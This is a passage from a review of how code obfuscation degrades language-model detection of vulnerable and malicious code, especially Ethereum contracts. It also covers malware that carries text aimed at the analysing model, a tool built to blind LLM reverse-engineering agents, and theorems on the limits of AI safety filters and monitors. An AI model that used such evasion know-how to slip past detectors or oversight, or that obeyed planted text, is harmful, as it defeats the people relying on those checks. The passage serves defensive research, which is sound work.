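| GPT-4o | 3 → 4 of 20 | 5 → 15 of 20 |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 5 → 4 of 20 | 8 → 13 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 → 2 of 20 | 8 → 14 of 20 |
| Total | 14 → 10 of 60 | 21 → 42 of 60 |

False alarms doubled, while missed flaws fell slightly. We would expect this if the models treated unfamiliar code as suspicious. Böke and Torka conclude instead that obfuscation made the models label vulnerable functions as harmless, but their table contradicts this.

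The study has weaknesses besides its size. It isn't clear whether the "before" scores refer to C source or to unobfuscated LLVM IR. If they refer to C source, part of the change may come from the switch to a less familiar language. The models also received the C source before the compiled versions, although Böke and Torka say they used a fresh chat for each result. The paper refers to malware detection, but the functions it tests contain unintended flaws rather than malicious code.

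Two other studies make the suspicion hypothesis more plausible. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (2026) found that language models are good at recognising obfuscation in a readable form of compiled Android code, but it doesn't show that recognising obfuscation makes a model more likely to call an app harmful. In the ChatGPT study, 45 of GPT-4's 375 false alarms concerned apparent flaws in code that could never run. Some control-flow obfuscation adds such code, so it could produce more of these false alarms.

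*AttackonCTF* (2026) reports a similar problem in hardware designs. As obfuscation increased to its maximum, one detector's detection rate fell from 83.3% to 54.3%, and its accuracy fell from 67.2% to 15.5% as false alarms increased. But this detector received a list of differences between two versions of a design, so every harmless edit was another potential false alarm. A scanner that has only one version of a contract would not have this source of false alarms.

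### Whether the rewritten programs still worked

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite each of 565 files in 12 ways, telling it to preserve the code's behaviour. They then checked all 6,780 rewritten files by hand and corrected the errors they found. They report no compilation, test runs or formal comparison of behaviour, and people can easily miss a small change in deliberately obfuscated code.

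For Solidity, the renaming also covered function names. This may leave a contract's flaw intact, but it changes the contract's external behaviour unless its callers change too.

The technique with the largest measured effect is also the one that leaves the most doubt about whether the rewritten code is equivalent to the original. It is a control-flow technique that replaces much of the original program, and the paper reports that it succeeded against the models in up to about 80% of cases in C and C++. DeepSeek-V3 found the listed flaw in 17% of the original C files but in only 1% after this rewriting. Yet the share of files in which it reported some flaw rose from 82% to 99%.

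The model may have been unable to handle the new structure and so reported generic problems. Or GPT-4o may have failed to carry the original flaw over into such a different program and introduced new ones, in which case the model's reports might have been correct. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have had to run the programs, or at least try to exploit the flaw in both versions.

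### Model size, family and reasoning

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how model size affects robustness. It first says that models with fewer than eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) are much more vulnerable to downgrades than larger ones, and that growth beyond that size adds little robustness. But in summarizing the same results, it says that models with eight billion parameters or more often have higher downgrade rates than smaller ones.

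Part of the confusion probably comes from counting downgrades without adjusting for how many flaws a model found originally. A weak model finds few flaws to begin with, so a low downgrade count doesn't show that it is robust. The boundary is also based on very few models, since only two of those with a stated size have fewer than eight billion parameters. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B, scored about the same on average on Solidity before and after obfuscation, while the much stronger o3-mini lost about five points.

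The paper is just as inconsistent about model families. It ranks DeepSeek as the least stable, followed by Llama, OpenAI and Qwen, which would make Qwen the most stable, but in the next sentence it describes Qwen as particularly susceptible. Elsewhere, it lists DeepSeek-V3 among the models with smaller losses.

Li and colleagues also report that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, detected more flaws in ordinary code but had more downgrades in the Qwen and Llama families. The improvement in detection doesn't hold for every pair. On Solidity, Qwen2.5-7B found 48% of the flaws, while the reasoning model built on a Qwen model of the same size found 29%. DeepSeek also trained the reasoning versions further on its own model's output, so it's hard to conclude from this study that reasoning itself makes a model more or less robust.

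### Coding agents

A coding agent combines a language model with tools and instructions for working on software. Li and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot running GPT-5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5-Codex. For each language, they chose five files with the most downgrades across the 15 models and five with the most upgrades, for a total of 40 files. Only ten were Solidity contracts, so one contract changes the score for its group of five by 20 percentage points.

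Before obfuscation, Copilot and Codex both found the listed flaw in all five of the Solidity contracts that had caused the most downgrades. After obfuscation, Copilot's lowest detection rate for any rewriting was 60%, and Codex's was 40%. Across all 12 rewritings, Codex missed the flaw in 13 of 60 cases (22%).

The paper is inconsistent about how the agents compare with ordinary models. It describes the agents as substantially more robust in the discussion, but one of its numbered findings is that obfuscation affects both to an almost identical extent, and the next is that agents generally withstand it better. The detailed scores are more consistent with the agents being more robust, but the selection of files favours them.

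Li and colleagues chose the files because the 15 ordinary models had changed their verdicts on them. Some of those changes were probably chance, and the agents' verdicts were not used in the selection, so the agents would tend to look more stable on these files even if they were no more robust in general. But the files might also be unusually hard for every model, which would make the agents look worse than they are. A fair comparison would test all the models on a fresh random sample.

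The agents' advantage could also come from GPT-5, which is newer than the models in the main test. To test this, Li and colleagues ran Copilot with DeepSeek-V3 instead. On the Python files it scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3 alone, which suggests that the underlying model matters more than the agent's tools. They also warn that switching models can leave an agent with only a partial understanding of the code, but the evidence for this is close to anecdotal because it comes largely from one Python file and one C++ file.

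### Translating protected code

A model may miss a flaw in obfuscated code because it misreads the code, or because it reads the code correctly but fails to recognize the flaw. A translation test can help distinguish these, since a working translation shows that the model recovered the program's intended behavior. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (Wen, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) tested seven models on translating short programs from C++, Go, Java and JavaScript into Python. It used 164 problems for each language and five obfuscation methods, covering renaming, formatting, code that never runs and a learned method designed to hinder language models. The researchers ran each translation against its tests.

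Another test used a form of normalisation, in which each model first tried to restore the obfuscated program to readable code and then translated the restored version. The table shows the percentage of translations that passed on the first attempt.

| Model | Plain | Obfuscated | Restored first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9 | 90.0 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3 | 90.5 | 88.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5 | 73.0 | 60.7 |
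| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8 | 59.6 | 61.8 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1 | 48.9 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 53.9 | 67.2 | 56.5 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 16.8 | 15.2 | 3.8 |

The two strongest models did about as well on obfuscated code as on plain code. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the table shows a gain of about two points, but the paper's text describes a loss of about three. Another model did much better on obfuscated code for no obvious reason, so the smaller differences in the table warrant some caution.

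Restoring the code first made things worse for six of the seven models. Wen and colleagues separate two effects. Let P, O and R be the sets of programs that a model translates correctly from plain, obfuscated and restored code. The rescue rate is the share of failures caused by obfuscation that restoration repairs, and the degradation rate is the share of successes on obfuscated code that it spoils, both counted among programs in P:

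$$\text{rescue} = \frac{|(P \setminus O) \cap R|}{|P \setminus O|}, \qquad \text{degradation} = \frac{|(P \cap O) \setminus R|}{|P \cap O|}$$

GPT-4.1 had a rescue rate of 69.8% and a degradation rate of 8.4%. The paper subtracts the second from the first and reports a positive net effect of 61.4 points, even though restoration lowered the model's accuracy. The subtraction is misleading because the two rates apply to groups of very different sizes. Suppose GPT-4.1 could translate 100 programs from plain code and 95 of them from obfuscated code. Restoration would rescue three or four of the five failures but turn about eight of the 95 successes into failures.

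Some of the restoration failures were small changes in what the code did, such as a loop that stopped one step too early. A security scanner that had a model tidy up a contract before judging it could make the same kind of error, and the tidied version might lose a flaw or trap that is in the real contract or contain one that isn't. A fixed program that standardises code is less likely to introduce such errors, but Wen and colleagues didn't test one.

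The results suggest that strong models can often follow short obfuscated programs, so when they fail to detect flaws in such programs, the cause may be poor judgement more than poor comprehension. But the test may have been too easy. The problems come from HumanEval, a popular benchmark whose solutions a model may have memorised, and the input could include the original problem description, so a model could write a correct Python function without following the obfuscated code. The test also left out the heavier kinds of control-flow obfuscation, which had some of the largest effects in the study by Li and colleagues.

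Even strong models made some use of names. Wen and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4.1 mistranslated a binary search, a standard textbook algorithm, after obfuscation replaced three variable names with single letters. It translated the program correctly once the names were restored.

### Newer models and false names

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (April 2026) is a case study of obfuscated code in which some names are false, not just uninformative. When Claude Opus 4.6 deobfuscated this code, some of the false names remained in its output, even when the same response showed a correct understanding of what the code did.

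A model may therefore interpret the code correctly and still fail to correct a misleading label. This matters particularly for malicious contracts, whose authors have a reason to choose names that reassure buyers. Most of the other tests replaced names with meaningless ones. A model might be more likely to flag a contract full of meaningless names and less likely to flag one with reassuring names, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

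Opus 4.6 is the newest model with known results on obfuscated code, and none are known for models from late 2026. Newer models probably miss fewer flaws in short contracts than the 2025 results suggest. It's harder to guess whether their verdicts are more stable, or whether they raise fewer false alarms on harmless obfuscated code, because hardly any studies measured either for older models.

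## Reports from malware analysis in use

Some security companies now report how well language models perform on obfuscated samples of the malware they find. These reports cover real attackers' code, which most experiments so far have not used. However, they mostly cover Windows programs and JavaScript, and most of their publishers sell security products.

### The problem of undetected cases

A field report can establish that attackers use a technique and show how one system handled the samples. It can't show how common the technique is, because analysts can count only the malware they find. Let s be the true share of malware that is obfuscated, and let r_o and r_p be the shares of obfuscated and plain malware that analysts detect. Among the malware they detect, the obfuscated share is

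$$q = \frac{s\,r_o}{s\,r_o + (1-s)\,r_p}$$

The more effectively obfuscation hides malware from analysts, the smaller the share of reported malware that is obfuscated. As a hypothetical example, if a quarter of all malware is obfuscated, and analysts detect 90% of plain malware but 30% of obfuscated malware, then only 10% of the malware they detect is obfuscated.

Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a sample that detection counts would have left out. The sample was a backdoor, which gives an attacker remote access to a computer, and most major security products for PCs and servers still didn't flag it on 4 June 2026. The security company Acronis had already documented this malware family, but its list of known files didn't include this copy. Microsoft gave the file to Project Ire, its AI agent for classifying malware, with no background information. The agent's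 account of what each function did matched Acronis's published analysis. This is a single case that Microsoft chose to publish, so it doesn't show how often the agent misses malware or flags harmless files.

The same problem weakens a broader conclusion in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026), that the malware's AI component "does not evade detection". McBroom works for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and studied malware that attackers had written with AI or built AI into. Unit 42 collected its 405 starting samples from its own analysis reports, VirusTotal and published research, so malware that nobody had noticed had little chance of being included. The study supports the narrower claim that existing tools catch the AI-enabled malware analysts already know about.

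### A tool against AI reverse engineering

In late October 2026, the developer Timo Zhang released Blind LLM Agents (BLA), an open-source tool intended to stop language models from reverse engineering commercial software (working out what it does from its compiled form) and copying its functions. Within weeks, somebody seems to have tried it on malware.

Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, described the case on 30 November in the report "Blinding LLM Agents". According to *The Latest Threat Research and Intelligence*, SentinelLABS's index of its reports, the tool slows analysis but fails to stop it. The Chinese trade publication CBINEWS gives the figures in *本用于对抗AI逆向工程的工具，正被拿来藏匿恶意代码* (2026).

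SentinelLABS searched VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with many antivirus engines and shows each engine's verdict. Between 31 October and 17 November, 210 files matched its detection rule for BLA. Only 32 had malicious verdicts from at least five engines. The other 85% may well have come from developers trying out a new tool for its stated purpose.

Two of the files looked like test builds of banking malware. They posed as part of SentinelOne's own security software, but they had no digital signature and were about 3 megabytes each, compared with 47 for the real program. Both came from the same uploader, and VirusTotal had no record of a web address where victims could have downloaded them. Bernadett-Shapiro considers them very likely to be variants of KREMLIN, a Brazilian toolkit. Elastic Security Labs' *The extension you never installed* describes KREMLIN as stealing banking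 sessions through a malicious browser extension. The files are evidence that a malware developer was experimenting with BLA, but there is no sign yet of an attack that used it.

SentinelLABS then tested whether the tool could defeat VerifiedIDA, its own framework in which a language model leads the reverse engineering. The researchers told the agent about BLA's decoys and gave it one of the two suspicious files. The agent worked out the malware's core behaviour without running the file.

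A second test used two sample programs that the BLA project published as benchmarks. One set of runs included the briefing and the other did not. The budget was 4 million tokens or 80 model responses, whichever came first, and there was also a time limit. The framework recovered the main findings in both sets. Without the briefing, it used up its budget before finishing its report, but it had already reached the same basic interpretation of the file.

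As CBINEWS describes it, this test compared briefed and unbriefed analysis of protected programs. It did not include the same programs without protection, so it doesn't show how much BLA added to the cost. The task was also easier in one respect than a scanner's, because the agent had to explain what a file did, and in the first test the researchers already had good reason to think the file was malicious. Neither test measured how often the agent would mistake a protected but harmless program for malware.

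Token use matters more for a scanner that has to check every contract. Zhang and colleagues counted about 39,000 new Ethereum contracts a day. At 4 million tokens each, checking them all would take 156 billion tokens a day. The real figure would be far lower, because contracts are much smaller than Windows programs and many are copies. But even a modest increase in tokens per contract could force the operator to analyse fewer contracts closely.

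BLA did not hide the two files from ordinary antivirus engines. Each had 19 malicious verdicts when SentinelLABS wrote its report, and 31 of 34 related builds had at least ten. SentinelLABS says the tool's traps can serve as detection signatures because they make protected files easy to recognise. But a signature for BLA would also match legitimate software protected with it. Only 32 of the 210 files had five malicious verdicts, so most engines evidently weren't flagging every protected file at the time.

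### Results from companies that sell protection

Thales, which sells software protection, reports the opposite outcome for its own product. For Thales' *THE MYTHOS ERA*, a tester asked Anthropic's Claude to find vulnerabilities in an application, once without protection and once with it, using the same prompt and initial tools. Claude found eight vulnerabilities in the unprotected version in three minutes. According to the account Security Boulevard (2026) carried in April, the protected run lasted nearly seven hours and used 332 million tokens. By then Claude had not recovered the application's logic, and it recommended stopping.

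Thales included a comparison with unprotected code, which the SentinelLABS test lacked, but it tested only one application, and the result helps it sell its product. SentinelOne sells malware detection and benefits from showing that protection fails. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different tools and tasks. Companies are less likely to publish tests in which their own products did badly, so a collection of such reports probably makes both protection and detection look better than they are.

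Two other companies' results help to explain how obfuscation can fail even when it makes a model much slower, because the model can still be faster than a person. Elastic tested a model on programs altered with Tigress, a powerful academic obfuscator, and found that heavy obfuscation sharply increased the time and cost of the analysis. In 2025, Check Point Research used AI to analyse XLoader, malware with several layers of encryption and many decoys, and cut the work from days to hours. Elastic compared a model's work on obfuscated and plainer code, whereas Check Point compared an analyst's work with and without a model.

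### Rewritten JavaScript at Unit 42

Unit 42's *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* describes an in-house experiment, but one that used real malicious JavaScript and the kind of classifier that Palo Alto Networks runs for its customers. It dates from around the end of 2024, since it describes detections from that November. The experiment is unusually close to detecting malicious Solidity because its target was a trained network that classified programs as malicious or not from their source code.

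Unit 42 used a language model to rewrite a few hundred malicious scripts, and the classifier's verdict changed from malicious to benign for 88% of them. The classifier's own scores guided the search for rewrites, so a fixed set of rewrites would probably change fewer verdicts. Unit 42 checked each rewritten script with a tool that simulates several possible executions and lists what the script would do, and discarded any whose behaviour had changed. The tool could have missed a difference, but this is a stronger check than reading the code by hand.

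The rewriting also affected detectors that weren't used in the search. In Unit 42's worked example, 13 security vendors on VirusTotal flagged the original script and none flagged the rewritten one, even four days later. Unit 42 reports "significant reductions" for the samples in general but gives no average, so it's unclear how typical the example was. VirusTotal verdicts also don't capture everything a security product might do, such as blocking a program for what it does once it runs.

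Unit 42 compared the entropy of the text, a measure of its randomness, for original scripts, scripts rewritten by a language model and scripts processed by a standard obfuscator. The language model's rewrites were much closer in entropy to the originals than the obfuscator's output was. A detector that works partly by treating strange-looking code as suspicious, as some prompted models seem to, would have less evidence for flagging scripts rewritten this way.

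Unit 42 then retrained its classifier on tens of thousands of rewritten samples and deployed it. The only measured result comes from a smaller experiment, in which the researchers generated 10,000 rewritten versions of phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier and added them to the training data. The detection rate on real malicious scripts from 2022 and later rose by 10%.

Testing on later samples is a good design because it helps keep near-duplicates out of the test. But Unit 42 gives neither the detection rate before retraining nor the false positive rate. If the original detection rate was 70%, a rise of 10% could mean 77% or 80%. And since the added samples were all malicious, the retrained model may simply flag more scripts overall, including harmless ones.

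The result also doesn't show how the retrained classifier would handle a new search. Risse and Böhme found that training on one kind of rewriting can fail against another, whereas Unit 42 found an improvement on scripts that had changed naturally. Its examples of later detections closely resemble older phishing scripts, with some names, comments and functions changed. The attackers may have been reusing old code without trying to evade this classifier. To measure robustness to deliberate evasion, Unit 42 would have had to repeat the search against the retrained classifier and see how far the 88% fell.

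In one place, Unit 42 credits the deployed model with detecting thousands of new phishing and malware pages a week, and in another with detecting tens of thousands of attacks. Recall cannot be calculated from either figure without the number of attacks the model missed.

### Text aimed at the analysing model

Some malware now carries text aimed at the language model that analyses it. ESET's *GuardBreaker* reported this in September 2026, and Fetterman's *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (2026), written for the security team Cisco Talos, reported it in October.

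Adding text to influence a model differs from obfuscation because the code itself can stay readable. A prompted model receives both its instructions and the code as text, so it may treat words in the code as instructions. It can also decline to answer. A fine-tuned classifier such as SmartIntentV2 doesn't follow instructions and cannot refuse. It scores every category whatever the input contains, so added text could only shift the scores, as any other unfamiliar words might.

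A prompted scanner can therefore give no verdict instead of answering "malicious" or "harmless", and the operator has to decide how to handle those files. If the system lets them through, a refusal has the same effect as a missed detection. Evaluations also need a rule for counting refusals. Suppose a scanner flags 80 of 100 malicious contracts, calls ten harmless and refuses to judge the other ten. Its recall is 80% if the evaluator counts refusals as misses, but 89% if the evaluator excludes them.

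Solidity source can carry such text as easily as any other code. Deleting the comments, as SmartIntentV2 does, would protect a prompted scanner from text placed there, but not from text elsewhere in the source. It would also remove benign comments that might have helped the scanner.

### Counting missed contracts

Analysts who study malicious contracts have an advantage over those who study other malware, because every deployed contract is on a public ledger. A researcher could run a detector on all the tokens launched in one month, wait until some had trapped their buyers' money, and then count how many of those the detector had flagged and how many it had missed. The count would be incomplete, since some traps might not have been used yet and some victims might never complain, but it would include contracts that the detector missed, unlike reports based on detected malware.

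Such a study would have to include contracts with no published source, which give a source-reading detector nothing to read. If p is the share of malicious contracts with public source and r is the detector's recall on those, its recall on all malicious contracts is

$$r_{\text{all}} = p \times r$$

With invented values of 0.6 for p and 0.9 for r, the detector would catch only 54% of malicious contracts. Making it more robust to obfuscation could raise r but would not help it detect the 40% without source. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 2% of Ethereum contracts have public source, but this is a poor guide to p. The share is probably higher among malicious tokens, because scammers who need to attract buyers have a reason to publish their code.

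A malicious-code detector would miss some contracts that criminals use, even with their source available. KREMLIN uses Ethereum smart contracts to look up the address of its command server, the computer that sends it orders. A contract that only stores this address doesn't harm anyone who calls it, and its code can be the same as that of a harmless contract that stores text.

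## What can be proved about robustness and filtering

A detector that passes a test may still fail on a rewriting the test didn't include, whereas a proof can cover every edit of a certain kind. Researchers have derived such a guarantee for code models, but only for renaming a few identifiers at a time. Older theorems limit what anyone can prove beyond that.

### Voting over altered copies

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof that verifying simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, March 2026) introduced ENBECOME, which relies on sampling instead of exact verification.

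ENBECOME works with an existing model and needs neither its weights nor further training. It makes 100 copies of each program. In each copy, it picks 90% of the identifiers at random and inserts, replaces or deletes characters in them, making the same change wherever a name occurs. The model classifies all the copies, and ENBECOME returns the most common verdict.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. Suppose a program has h identifiers, each copy leaves k of them unaltered, and an attacker renames r. The renaming can affect the vote only in copies that leave at least one of those r names unaltered, because in the others the procedure has overwritten everything the attacker changed. The share of copies that the attacker can affect is

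$$\beta = 1 - \binom{h-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}$$

Let p be the share of all possible copies that get the winning verdict. The 100 votes give a lower limit and an upper limit for p, each with 99.9% confidence. Han and colleagues certify the verdict against r renamings if

$$p_{\text{low}} - \beta\, p_{\text{high}} > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The verdict should then keep its majority whatever new names the attacker chooses.

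As an invented example, take a contract with ten names, one of which stays unaltered in each copy, and suppose 95 of the 100 copies get the verdict "malicious". The limits for p are about 0.845 and 0.989, and β is r/10. With three renamings, the left side is 0.845 − 0.3 × 0.989 = 0.548, which is enough. With four it is 0.449, so the certificate covers three renamings. (The paper sometimes uses k for the number of altered names, but with k = 9 the formula would certify nothing here.)

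### Gaps in the guarantee

ENBECOME only edits characters in the names it selects, but the proof assumes it blanks those names out, so that copies of the original and of the renamed program become identical. If an attacker renames "fee" to "reward", an altered copy might contain "rewaQrd", which doesn't resemble an altered "fee". The guarantee would hold for a version that replaced the selected names with blanks.

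The proof also multiplies β by the upper limit for p, which assumes that the winning verdict is no more common among the copies the attacker can affect than among the rest. Subtracting β itself instead removes this assumption. The example then gives 0.545 and still certifies three renamings. The repaired version uses only the lower limit, so the stated confidence of 99.9% is correct for it.

Even with both repairs, the certificate would apply only to a vote over all possible copies. In the worst case the example allows, the model would label 54.5% of those copies "malicious" after the renaming, and a fresh vote over 100 of them would still give the opposite verdict about one time in six. A certificate also shows only that a verdict is stable, not that it is correct.

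The guarantee covers only renamed identifiers, not changes to comments, statement order, data flow or control flow. It also can't cover wholesale renaming, which obfuscators often do. As long as each copy keeps at least one name, β is at least r/h, so the condition fails once an attacker renames half the names.

Long contracts make this worse. With 200 names and 20 left unaltered in each copy, even a unanimous vote would guarantee robustness to only five renamings. Altering more names in each copy would extend the guarantee to more renamings but give the model less information. The extreme case is replacing every name with the same placeholder, as Yefet and colleagues did. That needs no voting, so it seems the better choice for a detector that can do without names.

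### Measured results

In practice, the certificates covered few renamings. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT to find flaws, ENBECOME certified robustness to an average of 1.63 renamings in programs with an average of 6.55 identifiers. For clone detection, it certified an average of 2.39 renamings in programs with an average of 8.20 identifiers. Han and colleagues did not test Solidity.

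Resistance to actual attacks improved much more than these certificates would suggest. Across three attack methods, the average success rate against the flaw detector fell from 42.43% to 9.74%, compared with 21.77% for the better of two defences that retrain the model. For clone detection, the rate fell from 21.51% to 1.33%. Accuracy on ordinary code hardly changed. For flaw detection, it rose from 61.86% to 62.15%, although the paper's abstract calls the difference a drop.

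One of the attack methods also changes program structure. The guarantee doesn't cover such changes, but the method's success rate against the flaw detector still fell from 44.39% to 11.70%. This may be because the attacks depend on a precise combination of changes, which random edits to the names disrupt. Han and colleagues don't describe attacks that searched for weaknesses in the voting system, which might succeed more often. Other models remained easier to fool, and attacks still succeeded against GraphCodeBERT 25.46% of the time. The vote also took about 0.7 seconds per program for flaw detection, compared with 0.010 to 0.015 seconds for the retrained models.

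### Rice's theorem and Cohen's virus

ENBECOME's guarantee covers a narrow class of edits. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, rules out extending it to all behaviour-preserving rewriting for programs in general. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. It states that whether a program has such a property is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every program.

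Fred Cohen applied similar reasoning to malware. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984), a virus is a program that infects other programs, and the proof takes only a few steps:

1. Suppose a procedure D could tell, for every program, whether it is a virus.
2. Write a program P that runs D on P itself, and infects other programs only if D's answer is "not a virus".
3. If D answers "virus", P infects nothing, so the answer is wrong.
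4. If D answers "not a virus", P infects other programs, so the answer is wrong again.

Therefore, no such D can exist. Cohen (1987) developed the theory further in the journal article *Computer Viruses*. A later review by Selcuk, Orhan and Batur lists other undecidable problems in malware analysis, including detecting behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Many token traps work this way and may do nothing until a buyer tries to sell.

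Rice's theorem also limits robustness. Suppose a detector always returns a verdict, and rewriting a program without changing its behaviour never changes the verdict. The detector would then be deciding a property of behaviour for every program. By Rice's theorem, this is possible only if all programs have the property or none do, so the detector would give every program the same verdict. Any detector that tells some programs apart must therefore give different verdicts to some pair of programs that behave identically. This holds for fine-tuned classifiers, prompted models and hand-written rules.

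A perfect normaliser is impossible for the same reason. If a tool could convert all programs with the same behaviour to the same text, a detector would only need to compare the results.

These theorems rule out a detector that is right about every possible program, but useful detectors are still possible. A detector can be right about nearly every program that people actually write. It can also return "unknown" for some programs, or flag everything it can't prove harmless, which causes false alarms. And the theorems don't apply to properties of the text, such as whether a contract contains the word "blacklist", which a simple program can check.

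### Contracts that have to stop

Rice's theorem assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory, but a smart contract has neither. Ethereum charges for every instruction in units called gas, and a call ends when it finishes or runs out of gas. One can therefore determine whether a particular call will stop by running it.

A contract with a fixed gas limit and finite storage has finitely many possible inputs and states. A detector could in principle try them all, so a perfect detector for a precisely defined kind of trap is logically possible. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) make the same point about real computers in *LLM Censorship*, but add that a general method for verifying what programs do remains hard to build.

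Testing every possible input is impractical even for a simple function. The standard function transfer(address,uint256) takes a 160-bit address and a 256-bit amount, so it has 2^416 possible inputs, or about 10^125. A computer that tried a trillion trillion of them per second would need about 10^101 seconds. The result can also depend on the caller, the time and the contract's stored data. Storage persists between calls, so a trap may need a long series of transactions to set it up. The gas limit doesn't cap the length of that series, because it applies to each transaction separately.

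Analysis tools such as Mythril reason about whole groups of inputs instead of trying each one. This works for many contracts, but no known method does it quickly for all of them.

The gas limit weakens Cohen's argument. His program P has to run the detector on itself, and a contract can't do that within one call if the detector needs more computation than the gas limit allows. A large language model needs far more. The author of a trap can still run the detector on their own computer before deploying the contract, and adjust the code until it passes. But this search may fail, whereas Cohen's construction is guaranteed to defeat the detector.

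### Theorems about filters for language models

A safety filter usually has much less computing power than the language model it guards, and some theorems about filters depend on this gap. A contract scanner, by contrast, can use far more computing power than the contracts it checks.

Glukhov and colleagues study rules about what a text means or does, not which words it contains. A ban on generating malware is such a rule, and Rice's theorem applies to it with the same reservation about finite computers. Their second result holds even for texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer, such as encryption, that the user may know how to reverse it, and that a transformed version of a forbidden answer is also forbidden. Any text might then be a transformed forbidden answer, so a filter that checks only the output has to permit everything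 or nothing.

The result depends heavily on the last assumption, which requires the filter to reject a text merely because someone might be able to decode it into something harmful. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't hold for filters that also see the user's request, and that they didn't consider filters that use the model's internal state. They also argue that people can combine permitted answers into something forbidden if they know how the parts fit together. They recommend treating filtering as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, instead of relying on a better classifier.

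Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a different kind of limit, which they published in revised form as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). Their main theorem concerns filters that check requests. It makes three assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its weights.
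- Harmless requests are varied enough that there are very many of them.
- Certain cryptographic puzzles exist that are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve.

Under these assumptions, there are a model and a source of harmful requests for which no such filter can reliably tell the harmful requests from harmless ones. A second theorem covers filters that check outputs, including those with more computing power than the model. But harm in this theorem depends on long-term consequences that neither the model nor the filter can calculate, as might be the case for a complicated business plan. A filter has more information when it checks a short contract whose trap is visible in the code.

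The theorem about requests has a limited scope, which Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Greg Gluch, who co-authored the theorem. The model in the theorem is specially built to respond to hidden requests. The theorem doesn't show that someone can break an arbitrary deployed model, and it doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model it protects.

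Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body may have to filter models it can't inspect, so a filter should work for all of them, and one counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't. They conclude that auditors should have access to a model's weights. In the 2025 version, they also defend contrived constructions by pointing to the 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts, which stole over $60 million through a reentrancy flaw that had once seemed like a theoretical edge case. The attack is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it doesn't make this particular weakness likely in practice.

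### Published responses

Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal of Ball and colleagues' theorems, and the disagreement is mainly about what they imply. Ball and colleagues use them against a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others to guard AI agents with a separate AI that explains the world but pursues no goals. Bengio and others accept that the guard would have to be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues respond that one could then just use the guard and drop the untrusted system. This argument seems weaker than the theorems, because a system built only to judge actions may not be able to replace one built to carry them out.

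Großmann cites the theorems approvingly as limits on monitoring. But he notes that the related results on verifying AI systems describe worst cases and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. A scanner for ten kinds of trap in one programming language is much more restricted than a filter for everything a chatbot might write.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for the limits of filtering experimentally by putting several kinds of filter around existing language models and increasing the number of queries each filter could make. The measured rate of harmful output fell at first and then levelled off above zero for every model and filter. But they identified harm by keywords, so some of what remained could be harmless text containing those words. The experiment also can't show that a better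 filter would level off at the same rate.

### Worst cases and detection rates

A theorem about worst cases is compatible with almost any measured detection rate. Write D for a detector, y(x) for the right verdict on program x, and μ for the mix of programs that the detector receives. For programs in general, the following can both be true:

$$\forall D\ \exists x:\ D(x) \neq y(x), \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left[D(x) = y(x)\right] = 0.99$$

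The first statement doesn't show how common the failures are. The second is an average over μ, and it can change as soon as authors start writing code to evade the detector. Rice's theorem guarantees that some pair of equivalent programs will get different verdicts, but it took an experiment to show that Unit 42's search could change 88% of one classifier's verdicts on malicious JavaScript.

For a detector in use, it is more useful to know how much work it takes to find a rewriting that evades detection. None of these theorems gives that figure for an existing detector. Experiments can estimate it, but only for the search methods tested.

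## Language models as safety filters on code requests and generated code

The developer of a coding assistant can guard against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests. The developer can also add separate filters, one to check each request before the model answers and another to check the code the model writes. When a filter flags a request or code, the system can refuse, have the model revise its answer, or send the request to a less capable model.

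### AlquistCoder's two guardrails

*AlquistCoder*, by Kobza, Černý and colleagues, describes a complete system of this kind that they built for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a university competition. *PurpCode* (2025), a paper by another entrant, reports that five red teams (groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses) tried over three tournaments to get unsafe answers from the models of five developer teams.

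AlquistCoder consists of a coding model with eight billion parameters and two much smaller classifiers. Both classifiers are fine-tuned versions of ModernBERT, a newer relative of CodeBERT that also learned from a lot of code. A request goes through up to four steps:

1. The input guardrail labels the user's messages as benign, sensitive or malicious.
2. The coding model writes a full answer to a benign request, a short one without detailed explanations to a sensitive request, and a polite refusal to a malicious one.
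3. If the answer contains code, the output guardrail checks it for vulnerabilities, with the help of some hand-written rules.
4. If the guardrail flags the code, the coding model revises it, at most twice. The user gets the last revision without a further check.

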